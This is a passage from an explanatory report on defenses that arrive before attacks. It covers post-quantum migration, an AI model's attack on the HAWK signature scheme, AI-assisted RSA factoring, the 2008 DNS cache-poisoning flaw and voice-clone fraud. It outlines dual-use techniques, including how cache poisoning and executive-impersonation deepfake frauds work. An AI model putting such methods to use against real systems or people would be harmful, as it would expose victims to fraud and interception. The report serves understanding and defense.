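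*Is RSA broken?* summarizes the schedule NIST finalized in October 2026. Federal standards will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, so agencies may still use them but should be phasing them out. The standards will forbid both after 2035. The NSA's rules for classified and military systems have a first deadline of January 1, 2027, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). NIST announced on December 3 that it would soon move its own dates earlier.

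Deployment of post-quantum key agreement is well ahead of those deadlines. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it saw already used it. A few companies make most browsers and run much of the web's infrastructure, so they could switch it on through routine updates. As with the new banknotes, ordinary people did not have to do anything.

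Adoption of post-quantum signatures is further behind, partly because the signatures are large. The smallest ML-DSA signatures are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method, and a browser may check several each time it connects to a site. Companies' internal systems are also slow to change. Until recently, even Anthropic and OpenAI expected their own migrations to take several more years.

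No known crime has involved using a quantum computer to break encryption, so the lead time since Shor's warning is already 32 years. More than half of the web traffic in Cloudflare's figures had protected key agreement before any such attack. By the definition used for the other cases, key agreement on the web is on course to be an anticipatory defense.

### Mosca's inequality

With encryption, however, having the defense in place before the first attack may not be enough. An eavesdropper can record scrambled data today and unlock it years later. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Data are at risk if

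migration time + required secrecy time > time until an attack works

Suppose a hospital needs eight years to replace its encryption, its records must stay secret for ten years, and a working attack is 12 years away. Because eight plus ten is more than 12, some records are at risk even though the hospital will finish four years before the attack. The table shows which records are at risk.

| Record sent with the old encryption in | Must stay secret until | Years exposed after the attack arrives in year 12 |
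|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Year 11 | 0 |
| Year 2 | Year 12 | 0 |
| Year 5 | Year 15 | 3 |
| Year 8 | Year 18 | 6 |

The hospital would have to finish the migration in two years to avoid any exposure. If the attack came in year 5 instead, records from the five years before the migration began would also be exposed, and the hospital could do nothing now to protect copies that somebody had already made.

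Signatures are different because no one can forge them until an attack exists. For most signatures, the hospital only needs to finish migrating before year 12, which it will. That is a good reason to replace key agreement first. The exception is equipment that is hard to update, such as a medical device with a fixed key for checking new software.

The inequality is hard to apply because nobody knows how long it will be until an attack works. The risk also depends on who is collecting the data. The NSA warned in an advisory of December 2, 2026, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Intelligence services can store data for a decade in case they become able to read it. Most criminals want money sooner, so the date of a working attack probably matters more to them than the stored data.

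### HAWK

In 2022, NIST asked for more signature designs because it wanted a wider choice of methods. One candidate was HAWK, from an international team that included Leo Ducas (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). HAWK's signatures are much smaller than ML-DSA's. It passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third.

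Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model then found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a computing cost of roughly $100,000. The model worked with one researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to work out how one lattice has been turned into another. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. The model found such a symmetry, although one of its agents had dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

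The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but HAWK would then have lost much of its advantage over its rivals.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on July 28, which is an example of coordinated disclosure. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Anthropic sells access to its models and so has an interest in impressive results, but this one is easy to trust because the company released code that carries out the attack.

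No product had to change, and nobody lost money. The same discovery five years later might have meant replacing HAWK in millions of devices. Criminals could also afford a search like this one, which cost about a tenth of the average ransom in Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's second result was an improved attack on a version of AES weakened from its usual ten rounds to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack, but the attacker would still need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so real AES is in no danger. The time needed to check the attack is more worrying, because the model developed it in about a week and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. Open review will be less useful if attacks arrive faster than people can check them.

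### What the factoring records show

In September 2026 two people broke the record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, which a company founded by RSA's inventors published in 1991 to test how hard factoring was. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he seemed not to have used AI, though later accounts credit AI agents with helping. Then, on September 19, Weis (2026) published *RSA-896*, which gives the two factors of an 896-bit number. He had found the factors with Claude.

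Anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The result did not depend on a new mathematical idea. The factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to 30 GPUs running for a year.

RSA keys in use are normally at least 2,048 bits long. *Is RSA broken?* uses the standard formula for the best known factoring method to estimate that a number of that size is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Factoring it would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. The formula leaves out practical obstacles, such as memory, and the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude. But even if it were a thousand times too high, the method Weis used could not feasibly break these keys.

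Old 1,024-bit keys, by contrast, are only about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, which suggests roughly ten months on the machines that Weis used. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's AI agents found two ways in November to reduce the resources needed to attack such keys. Anyone still relying on them has good reason to stop, but most people already have, because NIST told US agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys after 2013. Thirteen years later, nobody has publicly factored the 1,024-bit challenge number, so here too the stronger protection came before the attack.

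The records show that AI can help one engineer do a job that previously took a team of specialists, using mathematics that was already public. They therefore provide little evidence about whether keys in use are safe from a better method.

### Why cryptographers can attack a design before release

Cryptographers can publish a design because its security is supposed to depend only on the key. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the machine. The central banks' banknote-detection software, by contrast, relied partly on secrecy.

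Researchers can also test a cipher without harming anyone, by making up a key, attacking it and showing that the answer is right. A candidate such as HAWK has no users, so publishing an attack on it puts no one at risk. Rival teams have good reason to look for flaws in each other's work, and breaking a well-known design makes a cryptographer's reputation.

Researchers can also measure an encryption standard's remaining safety margin, whereas carmakers have no formula for how close thieves are to defeating their locks. The researchers attack versions with fewer rounds or shorter keys, then calculate how much harder the full version would be to break.

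The greatest difference may be that NIST could wait. It spent almost eight years on the first contest and had no sales to lose. A phone maker that published its plans and invited attacks for that long would let rivals copy the plans and take its customers. The US government could also require its own agencies to adopt the winner, which gave other buyers and suppliers a reason to follow.

Open review covers the mathematics but not every program that uses it. Anthropic's model had already found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, where programmers had made mistakes implementing sound algorithms. Reviewers can also miss flaws for years, as they did with SIKE and HAWK, and their work continues after a standard is published.

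In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It showed that if designers enlarged these systems in a certain way, security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a panel of outside cryptographers, found the attack very far from practical. Using it to break even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it is unknown whether it will ever threaten the standards.

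CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far less effort. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both, and systems that let owners replace a method quickly. Google and Cloudflare used a hybrid when they tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019. When SIKE failed three years later, the elliptic-curve method paired with it still protected data recorded during the trial.

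### Weaknesses in encryption already in use

Openness is much harder once people depend on a system. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that the researchers had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

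Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US government offices had announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries. The offices judged that these were not an "immediate and widespread threat." The NSA told owners of classified and military systems to speed up their migration immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own migrations by mid-2027.

Nobody involved has officially named the affected methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the 256-bit elliptic curves common on the web are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that a source he trusted had told security expert Bruce Schneier the same about one of those curves. Cryptographers call a method broken when an attack takes less computation than the method was supposed to require,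 even if the attack is still impractical, so neither account establishes that anyone can read web traffic.

The new standards don't share these weaknesses because they rely on different mathematics. NIST began its contest to prepare for quantum computers, and ten years later it had replacements ready for a threat that apparently doesn't require one. If NIST had waited until a quantum computer existed, the government would now be telling people to leave their old encryption without a standardized replacement.

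The secrecy causes problems, though. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a week of rumors that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which can take important systems down. Companies also can't decide which systems to replace first if they don't know which methods are weak. But publishing the details would also help attackers, and most of the systems that use the old methods could not change in time.

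## The 2008 internet address flaw, repaired in secret

Years before Anthropic and OpenAI did so, a group of software makers kept a serious internet weakness secret while people prepared for it. The American security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found that a criminal could send people to a false website even when they typed the right address. In 2008, the group hid the flaw for more than three months so that they could all release a patch on the same day.

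### How a forged answer gets in

The domain name system, or DNS, is the internet's address book. Computers find each other by number, so when someone types a name such as example.com, a name server looks up the matching number. Most people use a name server run by their internet provider. If that server doesn't have the number, it queries other name servers until it gets an answer. It then stores the answer for a set time, from seconds to days, and gives it to every customer who requests it.

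In an attack called cache poisoning, a forger tries to send the name server a false answer before the real one arrives. If the server accepts it, the server's customers go to the forger's site until the stored answer expires. In MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Paul Mockapetris, who laid the foundation of DNS in 1983, recalled cases from as early as 1989. According to Sophos, a 1993 paper by Christoph Schuba described the technique publicly.

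The main protection in 2008 was a random number. Each request carried one of 65,536 possible numbers, and the server accepted only a reply with the same number. A computer can make that many guesses very quickly, but a forger had few chances to guess because the server stored the real answer once it arrived and had no reason to ask again until it expired. *Black Ops 2008* (Kaminsky, 2008) gives the example of a forger who gets in 100 guesses and then has to wait a day to try again. With about a 1 in 655 chance each day, the forger would need almost two years on average to succeed.

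Kaminsky found a way around the wait while looking for a faster way to stream video. A forger could use his idea to make a name server send new queries immediately, as often as the forger liked. In his tests, poisoning a server took as little as ten seconds.

### A second number to guess

The patch gave forgers a second number to guess. Every request also carries a port number, which tells the other server where to send its reply. Most name servers picked one port when they started up and kept using it, so a forger could learn it. A patched server picks a new port at random for each request. The forger has to get both numbers right in the same reply, which multiplies the number of possible combinations.

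| Ports the server chooses from | Possible combinations | Time needed at the speed of Kaminsky's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (before the patch) | 65,536 | 10 seconds |
| 2,500 | 164 million | 7 hours |
| 32,768 | 2.1 billion | 4 days |
| 65,536 (the theoretical maximum) | 4.3 billion | 8 days |

The two middle rows show the range Kaminsky gave for patched servers. The times are scaled up from his ten seconds, but they are realistic for an attacker with a very fast connection. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) reports that the programmer Evgeniy Polyakov poisoned a patched server in under ten hours over a fast local network. Most attackers would have to work over the slower public internet, and hours of heavy traffic are much easier to notice and block than ten seconds of it.

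Kaminsky and the software makers accepted this imperfect fix because better ones would have been harder to deploy. They wanted to protect every name on the internet without changing how DNS worked or waiting for the names' owners to act. One proposal would have changed a single character in the software so that servers kept certain stored addresses until they expired. But if Google moved one of its name servers, other servers might keep using the old address for 95 hours. Kaminsky thought no company would install a patch that could cause a four-day outage.

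Random ports were also an old idea. Daniel Bernstein had built them into djbdns, the DNS software he released in 2000, which protected its users from an attack he had almost certainly never seen. PowerDNS had added them in 2006. In CircleID's *An Astonishing Collaboration*, which reprints his announcement, Kaminsky concedes that Bernstein had been right all along.

Few others had followed him. In *Patching Nameservers*, Lendl and Kaplan (2008) examined requests reaching one of the servers for Austrian web addresses and found that only about 15 percent of the name servers sending them used random ports before the announcement. Speed may be part of the reason, since the patch for BIND, the most widely used DNS software, could slow down busy servers. A working defense had been available for eight years, but most operators had not felt enough urgency to install it.

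### Three months of preparation

Kaminsky phoned Paul Vixie, whose organization, the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), maintains BIND. Vixie understood the problem in about 20 seconds and told Kaminsky never to repeat it over an unsecure cell phone. On March 31, engineers from companies including Microsoft and Cisco met at Microsoft's headquarters. Some had flown in without knowing what the flaw was.

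CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, then contacted about 150 vendors. According to CERT's own case study, *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), CERT/CC first asked which vendors had written their own DNS software, without giving details of the flaw. A second message described the flaw and gave a timetable. The effort was large for its time, though Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws, is much larger.

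The vendors had to act together because attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. If Microsoft had gone first, its patch might have helped criminals attack Cisco's customers. Random ports revealed little about the flaw, because they protect against many kinds of forgery. On July 8, the vendors released their patches, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for about 30 days. He planned to explain the flaw on August 6 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

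The coordination had gaps. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) lists 91 vendors and still gives the status of more than 40 as "unknown." One is AT&T, which CERT/CC first notified on April 21.

### The leak and the first attacks

The secret lasted 13 days. On July 21, the German researcher Halvar Flake posted a guess about the flaw, and the security company Matasano, which knew the details, confirmed it in a post. Matasano took the post down, and eWeek reported that the company apologized, but copies had already spread. Working attack programs appeared on July 23.

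On July 29, H D Moore found that an AT&T name server in Texas was sending people to a fake Google page. Moore ran Metasploit, a security-testing kit that had just added an attack program for the flaw, but the attackers had written their own, according to The Register's *Black hats attack gaping DNS hole* (2008). They were making money from hidden advertisements. In Rapid7's *DNS Attacks in the Wild* (2008), Moore called the incident a "five minute annoyance" in which nobody stole any data. The same method could have sent customers to a fake bank. Moore then tested 19 of AT&T's regional name servers and found that 12 still used fixed ports.

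Estimates of how exposed everyone else was differ by source. The table combines the Austrian data and Lendl's follow-up to *Patching Nameservers* (2008) with results from Kaminsky's website, where people could test their own name servers. eWeek's *Researcher Urges Prompt Patch to Fix DNS Flaw* gives the first of those results and The Register the other two. The November figure comes from an industry survey reported in Claburn's *25% Of DNS Servers Still Vulnerable To Kaminsky Flaw* (2008).

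| Date in 2008 | Group measured | Share still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| July 8–13 | Tests on Kaminsky's site | 86% |
| July 21 | Busy Austrian name servers | 66% |
| Week of July 21 | Tests on Kaminsky's site | 51% |
| July 27 | Busy Austrian name servers | 62% |
| July 31 | Tests on Kaminsky's site | 35% |
| Early August | Organizations' name servers, Faber's data | 25% |
| November | Industry survey of name servers | 25% |

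People who visited Kaminsky's site were already worried about the flaw, so they probably patched sooner than most. The Austrian figures are probably more typical of servers, but they overstate the danger to users because the biggest providers tended to patch first. The vulnerable share in Austria, weighted by the number of requests, was 42 percent on July 27. Kaminsky said internet providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers by early August.

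Kaminsky had also spent months phoning the companies whose failure would do the most harm, including the certificate authorities, which vouch for a website's identity and often relied on DNS to check who owned it. In *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure*, Kaminsky (2009) recalls expecting half of all servers to have the patch after a year. About two-thirds had it well before then.

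Lead time was three weeks, from the announcement on July 8 to the AT&T attack. The defense lag was close to zero, because adoption of the patch reached its half-way point at about the time of that attack. It got there earlier among visitors to Kaminsky's site and later among Austrian servers. WannaCry's victims had a patch available for two months and still suffered a disaster, so speed alone doesn't explain the better result in 2008. In 2008, a provider could also protect all its customers by updating a few servers, and the first known criminals wanted only advertising money.

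The patch counts as an anticipatory defense because no documented wave of attacks followed. Some attacks probably went unreported. In July, Kaminsky knew of some he could not disclose because he had signed confidentiality agreements, and a poisoned server at a Chinese internet provider came to light in August. The ten-second tests and the attack on AT&T suggest that the danger was real.

### The dispute over secrecy

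Many security researchers disliked being asked to keep quiet, and some suspected that Kaminsky was promoting his conference talk. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano publicly doubted that the announcement was significant. He and another skeptic, Dino Dai Zovi, changed their minds after Kaminsky explained the flaw to them on a conference call.

Secrecy also made it harder to decide whether to install the patch, which could slow down busy servers and interfere with some corporate firewalls. Bejtlich (2008), in *Re: Speculation*, a message to the security mailing list Dailydave, objected that people who advise managers can't just tell them to "trust Dan." Vixie (2008) replied in the same thread by asking whether Bejtlich would have preferred full details on the first day, when criminals could have used them before anyone had time to patch. He added that managers didn't have to rely on Kaminsky alone,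 because a group of DNS experts had examined the flaw and were vouching for it.

In another reply, Aitel (2008) saw no reason not to investigate the flaw openly. He thought people who called silence "responsible" were being condescending or protecting their shareholders.

Flake (2008) raised a more careful objection in *DNS Speculation*. He agreed with withholding the details until vendors had patches, and with Kaminsky's decision not to publish them immediately afterward, but argued that silence among other researchers gave administrators no extra time. If an ordinary researcher would need eight days to work out the flaw, a talented criminal with money at stake might need two. If nobody speculates in public, administrators don't learn how little time they have and may believe they have the full 30 days.

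Flake had no background in the subject and had spent only a few minutes every other evening reading an introductory text, but he was right about how quickly someone could find the flaw. Kaminsky later said the first person to work it out needed about two days.

Even so, the delay probably helped. No attack is known from the 13 days before the leak, whereas attack programs appeared two days after it and the AT&T attack came within eight days. The leak did not cause a rush to patch in Austria, where the vulnerable share fell by only four points in the next six days, though Lendl's method was slow to register new patches. Faber concluded that the private months had added little risk and that 30 days would have been enough, though CERT was judging its own work. A quarter of the servers in his data were still vulnerable after a month, so another two weeks of silence would have protected many people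 but not the customers of those servers.

Kaminsky's call with Ptacek and Dai Zovi suggests a compromise. If he had briefed a few independent skeptics before July 8, administrators would have had more reason to trust the announcement. But each extra person who knows the secret can leak it, as Ptacek's company then did.

### Signed address records

Random ports make it harder to forge an answer but don't prevent it. The fuller remedy is DNSSEC, a system of signed address records that engineers first specified in 1997. The owner of a name signs its records with a private key, and a name server checks the signature with the matching public key. The level above certifies that public key, so .com certifies the key for example.com. A forger who guesses both random numbers still can't produce the signature without the private key.

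ISC's *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), its notice about the flaw, called DNSSEC the only full solution. But a survey that November found it on only 0.002 percent of the DNS zones tested, according to ADTmag's *DNS Security Still a Concern* (2008). Managing the keys was a nuisance, and some software didn't support them. DNSSEC also had the problem that delayed chip cards in the United States, since owners get little benefit from signing their records until many servers check them, and checking is of little use until many owners sign.

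DNSSEC gained some support after Kaminsky found the flaw, including from Kaminsky, who had been neutral about it at best. The US government required .gov addresses to use it by the end of 2009. The operators of the top level of DNS signed their records in 2010, and .com followed in 2011. This lets the owner of a .com name sign its records and have servers check them all the way up to the top level, but most owners still don't.

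One reason is that the web now has another defense. In 2008, Kaminsky found that almost no sites except financial ones used encryption throughout. Most sites now do, so a browser that reaches a false address will normally warn the user that the site can't prove its identity. Those who did adopt DNSSEC mostly sign with RSA or elliptic curves, which they will have to replace, and the new signatures are large and fit poorly into DNS replies, which are usually small.

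## Cloned voices and fabricated images in fraud and sexual extortion

A browser can warn its user when a website fails to prove its identity, but someone who answers the phone usually has only the caller's number and voice to go on, and criminals can now fake both. Synthetic media are voices, images or video generated or altered with AI. They include cloned voices and deepfakes, which are convincing fakes of real people. Criminals use synthetic media to trick people into sending money and to blackmail them with fabricated sexual images.

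### The 2020 ranking

In February 2019, University College London invited 31 people from universities, companies, police forces and government to a two-day workshop on crimes that AI might make possible within 15 years. Working in small groups, they sorted the crimes on four scales: harm, profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. The organizers averaged the results for 18 kinds of crime and combined them:

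severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

Because the ranking used the smaller sum, a crime ranked high only if it was both damaging and likely to succeed.

Impersonation by fake audio or video ranked first. Participants imagined criminals video-calling elderly people while posing as their children, or using a fake voice to get into a secure system. They doubted that software could keep detecting the fakes in the long term, and thought changes in people's behavior might be the only effective defense. The other crimes in the top group were AI-written fake news, tailored scam messages, large-scale blackmail, attacks on AI-controlled systems and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons.

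In August 2020, University College London's *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* urged policymakers to act before new "crime harvests" occurred, borrowing Pease's term. The first known fraud with a cloned voice had happened 17 months earlier.

### Three frauds

That fraud took place in March 2019, a month after the workshop. The head of a British energy company took a call from someone he thought was his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within an hour. He sent €220,000 ($243,000), according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). He found the request "rather strange," he wrote in an email quoted in Daily Herald's *An AI first*, but the voice persuaded him. The story comes from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which would not name the company, so outsiders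 can't rule out that a skilled human mimic made the call.

Public warnings had come about two years earlier. In April 2017, the Canadian start-up Lyrebird released imitations of Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's voices and warned that recordings might no longer be reliable evidence.

In January 2024, the British engineering company Arup lost about a hundred times as much. An employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He then joined a video call with what he took to be the CFO and other colleagues, the South China Morning Post reported. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, according to Fortune (2024).

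Arup confirmed to Fortune that the criminals used fake voices and images, but accounts differ on how many people they impersonated on the call. Fortune describes deepfakes of several staff members, whereas the law firm Stewarts mentions only a deepfake of the CFO. Police said the callers posed as "senior officers of the company," according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The largest of the three losses was at Fideuram, a private bank owned by Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to be from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign deal. He then got a phone call, seemingly from a lawyer he knew, confirming it. Emails that appeared to be from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that the chairman recognized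 the lawyer's voice, and that the finance director sent the money on the chairman's instructions.

Fideuram paid out €95 million ($108 million), mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. After its internal controls raised the alarm, a Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and prosecutors found another €13 million in Portugal. At least €36 million is still missing. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.

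Criminals impersonated executives long before they could clone voices. Il Giornale lists earlier deceptions that cost two other Italian companies €18 million and €5.5 million. Cloning seems to have made an old fraud more convincing, so some of the losses from cloned-voice fraud might have happened without it.

### Voice Engine and the banks

In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model that needed a single 15-second recording to produce speech that closely resembled the speaker. The company said in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that it would not release the model widely for the time being because it could be misused. It gave access to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also added a hidden watermark to the audio so that it could trace a recording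 to its origin.

This caution limited the misuse of only one model, and it came five years after the first known fraud. Other companies were already selling voice cloning. In February 2023, a Vice reporter used a clone made with one such product to get into his own Lloyds Bank account by phone.

OpenAI also advised banks to phase out voice authentication. A bank that uses it stores a statistical description of the customer's voice and compares each caller with that description. Like the magnetic stripe on a payment card, a voice is a fixed pattern that someone can copy. Customers expose their voices whenever they post a video of themselves speaking, and they can't get a new voice after someone copies it.

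Banks have been slow to follow the advice. Sellers of voice authentication opposed it from the start, and ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024) called it "misguided." In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a Federal Reserve event that AI had defeated the banks' voice checks (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Says AI Has 'Defeated' Bank Voice ID Protections*). The following February, *Banks Are Wrong* (2026), a post on the consumer blog Scamicide, said that many banks still offered the checks and described them as safe. That September, PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) described establishing trust as a problem banks still faced. None of these sources counts the banks that have dropped voice checks, so the pace of change is uncertain.

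A safer replacement for voice checks is an app that holds a secret key on the customer's phone, much as a chip card does. The bank can then check the key, however convincing the caller sounds. But some customers depend on voice checks. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people who use government services, one participant said that face checks were inaccessible to them and that voice checks might be the easiest for AI to defeat. A bank that drops voice checks needs a replacement that works with a screen reader.

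### How much money is involved

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the most detailed American figures. The agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses. The table shows the types of crime most relevant to this section.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
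|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for frauds like the one at Arup, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Confidence fraud includes "distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these calls.

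The totals could be too high or too low. The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. That would include a complaint about a fraudster who used no AI but promised profits from an AI trading program that didn't exist. It also includes scams in which a chatbot wrote the messages and nobody faked a voice or face. But victims who never suspect a fake won't mention one, and the FBI thinks many investment fraud victims don't realize how far AI was involved.

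The FBI's breakdown is also incomplete. The types of crime it lists add up to only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints, though these account for nearly 90 percent of the losses. One large case can also change how large the losses appear. Fideuram lost more than three times the total losses that the FBI recorded from AI-related business email compromise in 2025.

The FBI's figures can't show a reliable trend either, because this was the first year it published them, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that reported incidents are increasing, but that there is limited systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled crimes are.

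### Defenses that don't depend on spotting the fake

Fakes will probably keep improving, so it helps to ask which defenses would still work if a fake were perfect.

| Defense | What it relies on | Against a perfect fake |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back | A phone that the real person controls | Works |
| Second approval | Another person who checks independently | Works |
| Family code word | A secret that the impostor doesn't know | Works |
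| Detection software | Flaws in the fake | Fails |
| Provenance marks | A signed record of a file's origin | Works only where people expect a mark |
| Generator safeguards | A company that refuses to make the fake | No help once the fake exists |
| Caller ID checks | The phone company's record of the number | Works for the number, not the voice |

In a callback, the person who receives a request hangs up and phones the supposed sender on a number already on file. Fideuram's chairman got a phone call confirming the request, but the criminals had placed it. If he had called the lawyer's office himself, he would have reached the real lawyer, who knew nothing about the deal.

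The FBI was already recommending this defense against fake emails before 2019, so it is older than the attack. Like the backup in the ransomware case, it costs little and is easy to neglect. It takes time, and an employee may not want to question the boss, particularly about a secret deal that has to close within the hour. A company can make the call less awkward by requiring it for every large payment, whoever asks for the money.

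Requiring a second person's approval works only if that person checks the request independently. An impostor who can fool one employee in ten would fool two who check independently only about once in a hundred attempts. If the second employee trusts the first, the chance is still one in ten. Fideuram's payments involved two senior people, but the finance director was acting on the chairman's word.

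Spreading payments out can also limit the loss. Arup's 15 transfers averaged about $1.7 million each, so a call to head office after the first one might have saved more than 90 percent of the money. Fideuram recovered more than half of its loss because its controls detected the fraud while banks could still freeze some of the funds. Companies have good reason to adopt these procedures, since rules such as Britain's requirement to reimburse tricked payers do not cover a business of Arup's size.

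Families can use a similar check. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* described a family that agreed on code words after criminals used AI-generated voices to fake emergency calls to older people she knew. The family did this without help from any institution. A frightened parent may forget to ask for the word, so hanging up and calling the child's own phone is a useful alternative.

In testimony to the US Senate's Aging Committee, Benda (2026) warned against describing older people as unsophisticated, because professional criminals deliberately exploit their trust, fear and family ties. Agreeing on a procedure in advance helps because nobody then has to think of one during a convincing call.

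### Detection software

Detection software looks for traces that generators leave, such as unnatural frequencies in speech or inconsistent lighting on a face. It does well in laboratory tests, where the fakes often come from the same generators that its makers used to train it, but worse on the fakes that people encounter outside the laboratory.

A better test is Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of real and fake recordings and images that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, freely available detectors scored about half as high on its videos as on older test sets. The best commercial products did better, correctly classifying about 89 percent of audio, 82 percent of images and 78 percent of video. Generators and some detectors have improved since 2024, so these figures are only a rough guide to current accuracy.

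When fakes are rare, even a detector that is 90 percent accurate will mostly flag genuine calls. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls and 100 of them use cloned voices. A detector that is right 90 percent of the time, for real and fake voices alike, catches 90 of the fakes. It also flags 9,990 genuine customers, so only about one flagged call in 112 is a fake. The bank can't refuse service to all those people, but it can use the warning to decide who gets an extra check, such as a call back or a request to confirm the payment in its app.

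Detectors became widely available only after the first frauds. Like microprinting on banknotes, they also become less useful as the criminals' equipment improves.

### Marks of origin and limits on generators

Provenance marks record where a picture or recording came from. Under the main standard, Content Credentials, a camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed description of how the file was made. If someone alters the file afterward, the signature no longer matches it.

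This works well for a news agency that wants to prove its photographs are genuine. It does little against fraud, because a criminal leaves out the mark. Most genuine files have no mark either, so a missing one doesn't show that a file is fake. Many websites also strip the mark when someone uploads a file, and an ordinary phone call has no way to carry one.

A watermark such as the one in Voice Engine's output is harder to remove because it is part of the sound itself. But somebody has to run the right software to find it, and a criminal can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

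The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognize it, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, objects that the Act has a "gaping hole" where rules on identity verification should be. The objection is fair for fraud, because an impostor phoning a bank will ignore a labeling rule, even if the rule can inform people who watch an honest company's advertisement.

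Safeguards in the generators can make fakes harder to produce. OpenAI proposed that any widely available voice service should verify that the speaker agreed to the cloning and block voices too similar to those of prominent people. A service could verify consent by having the speaker read out a random sentence, which an old recording would not contain.

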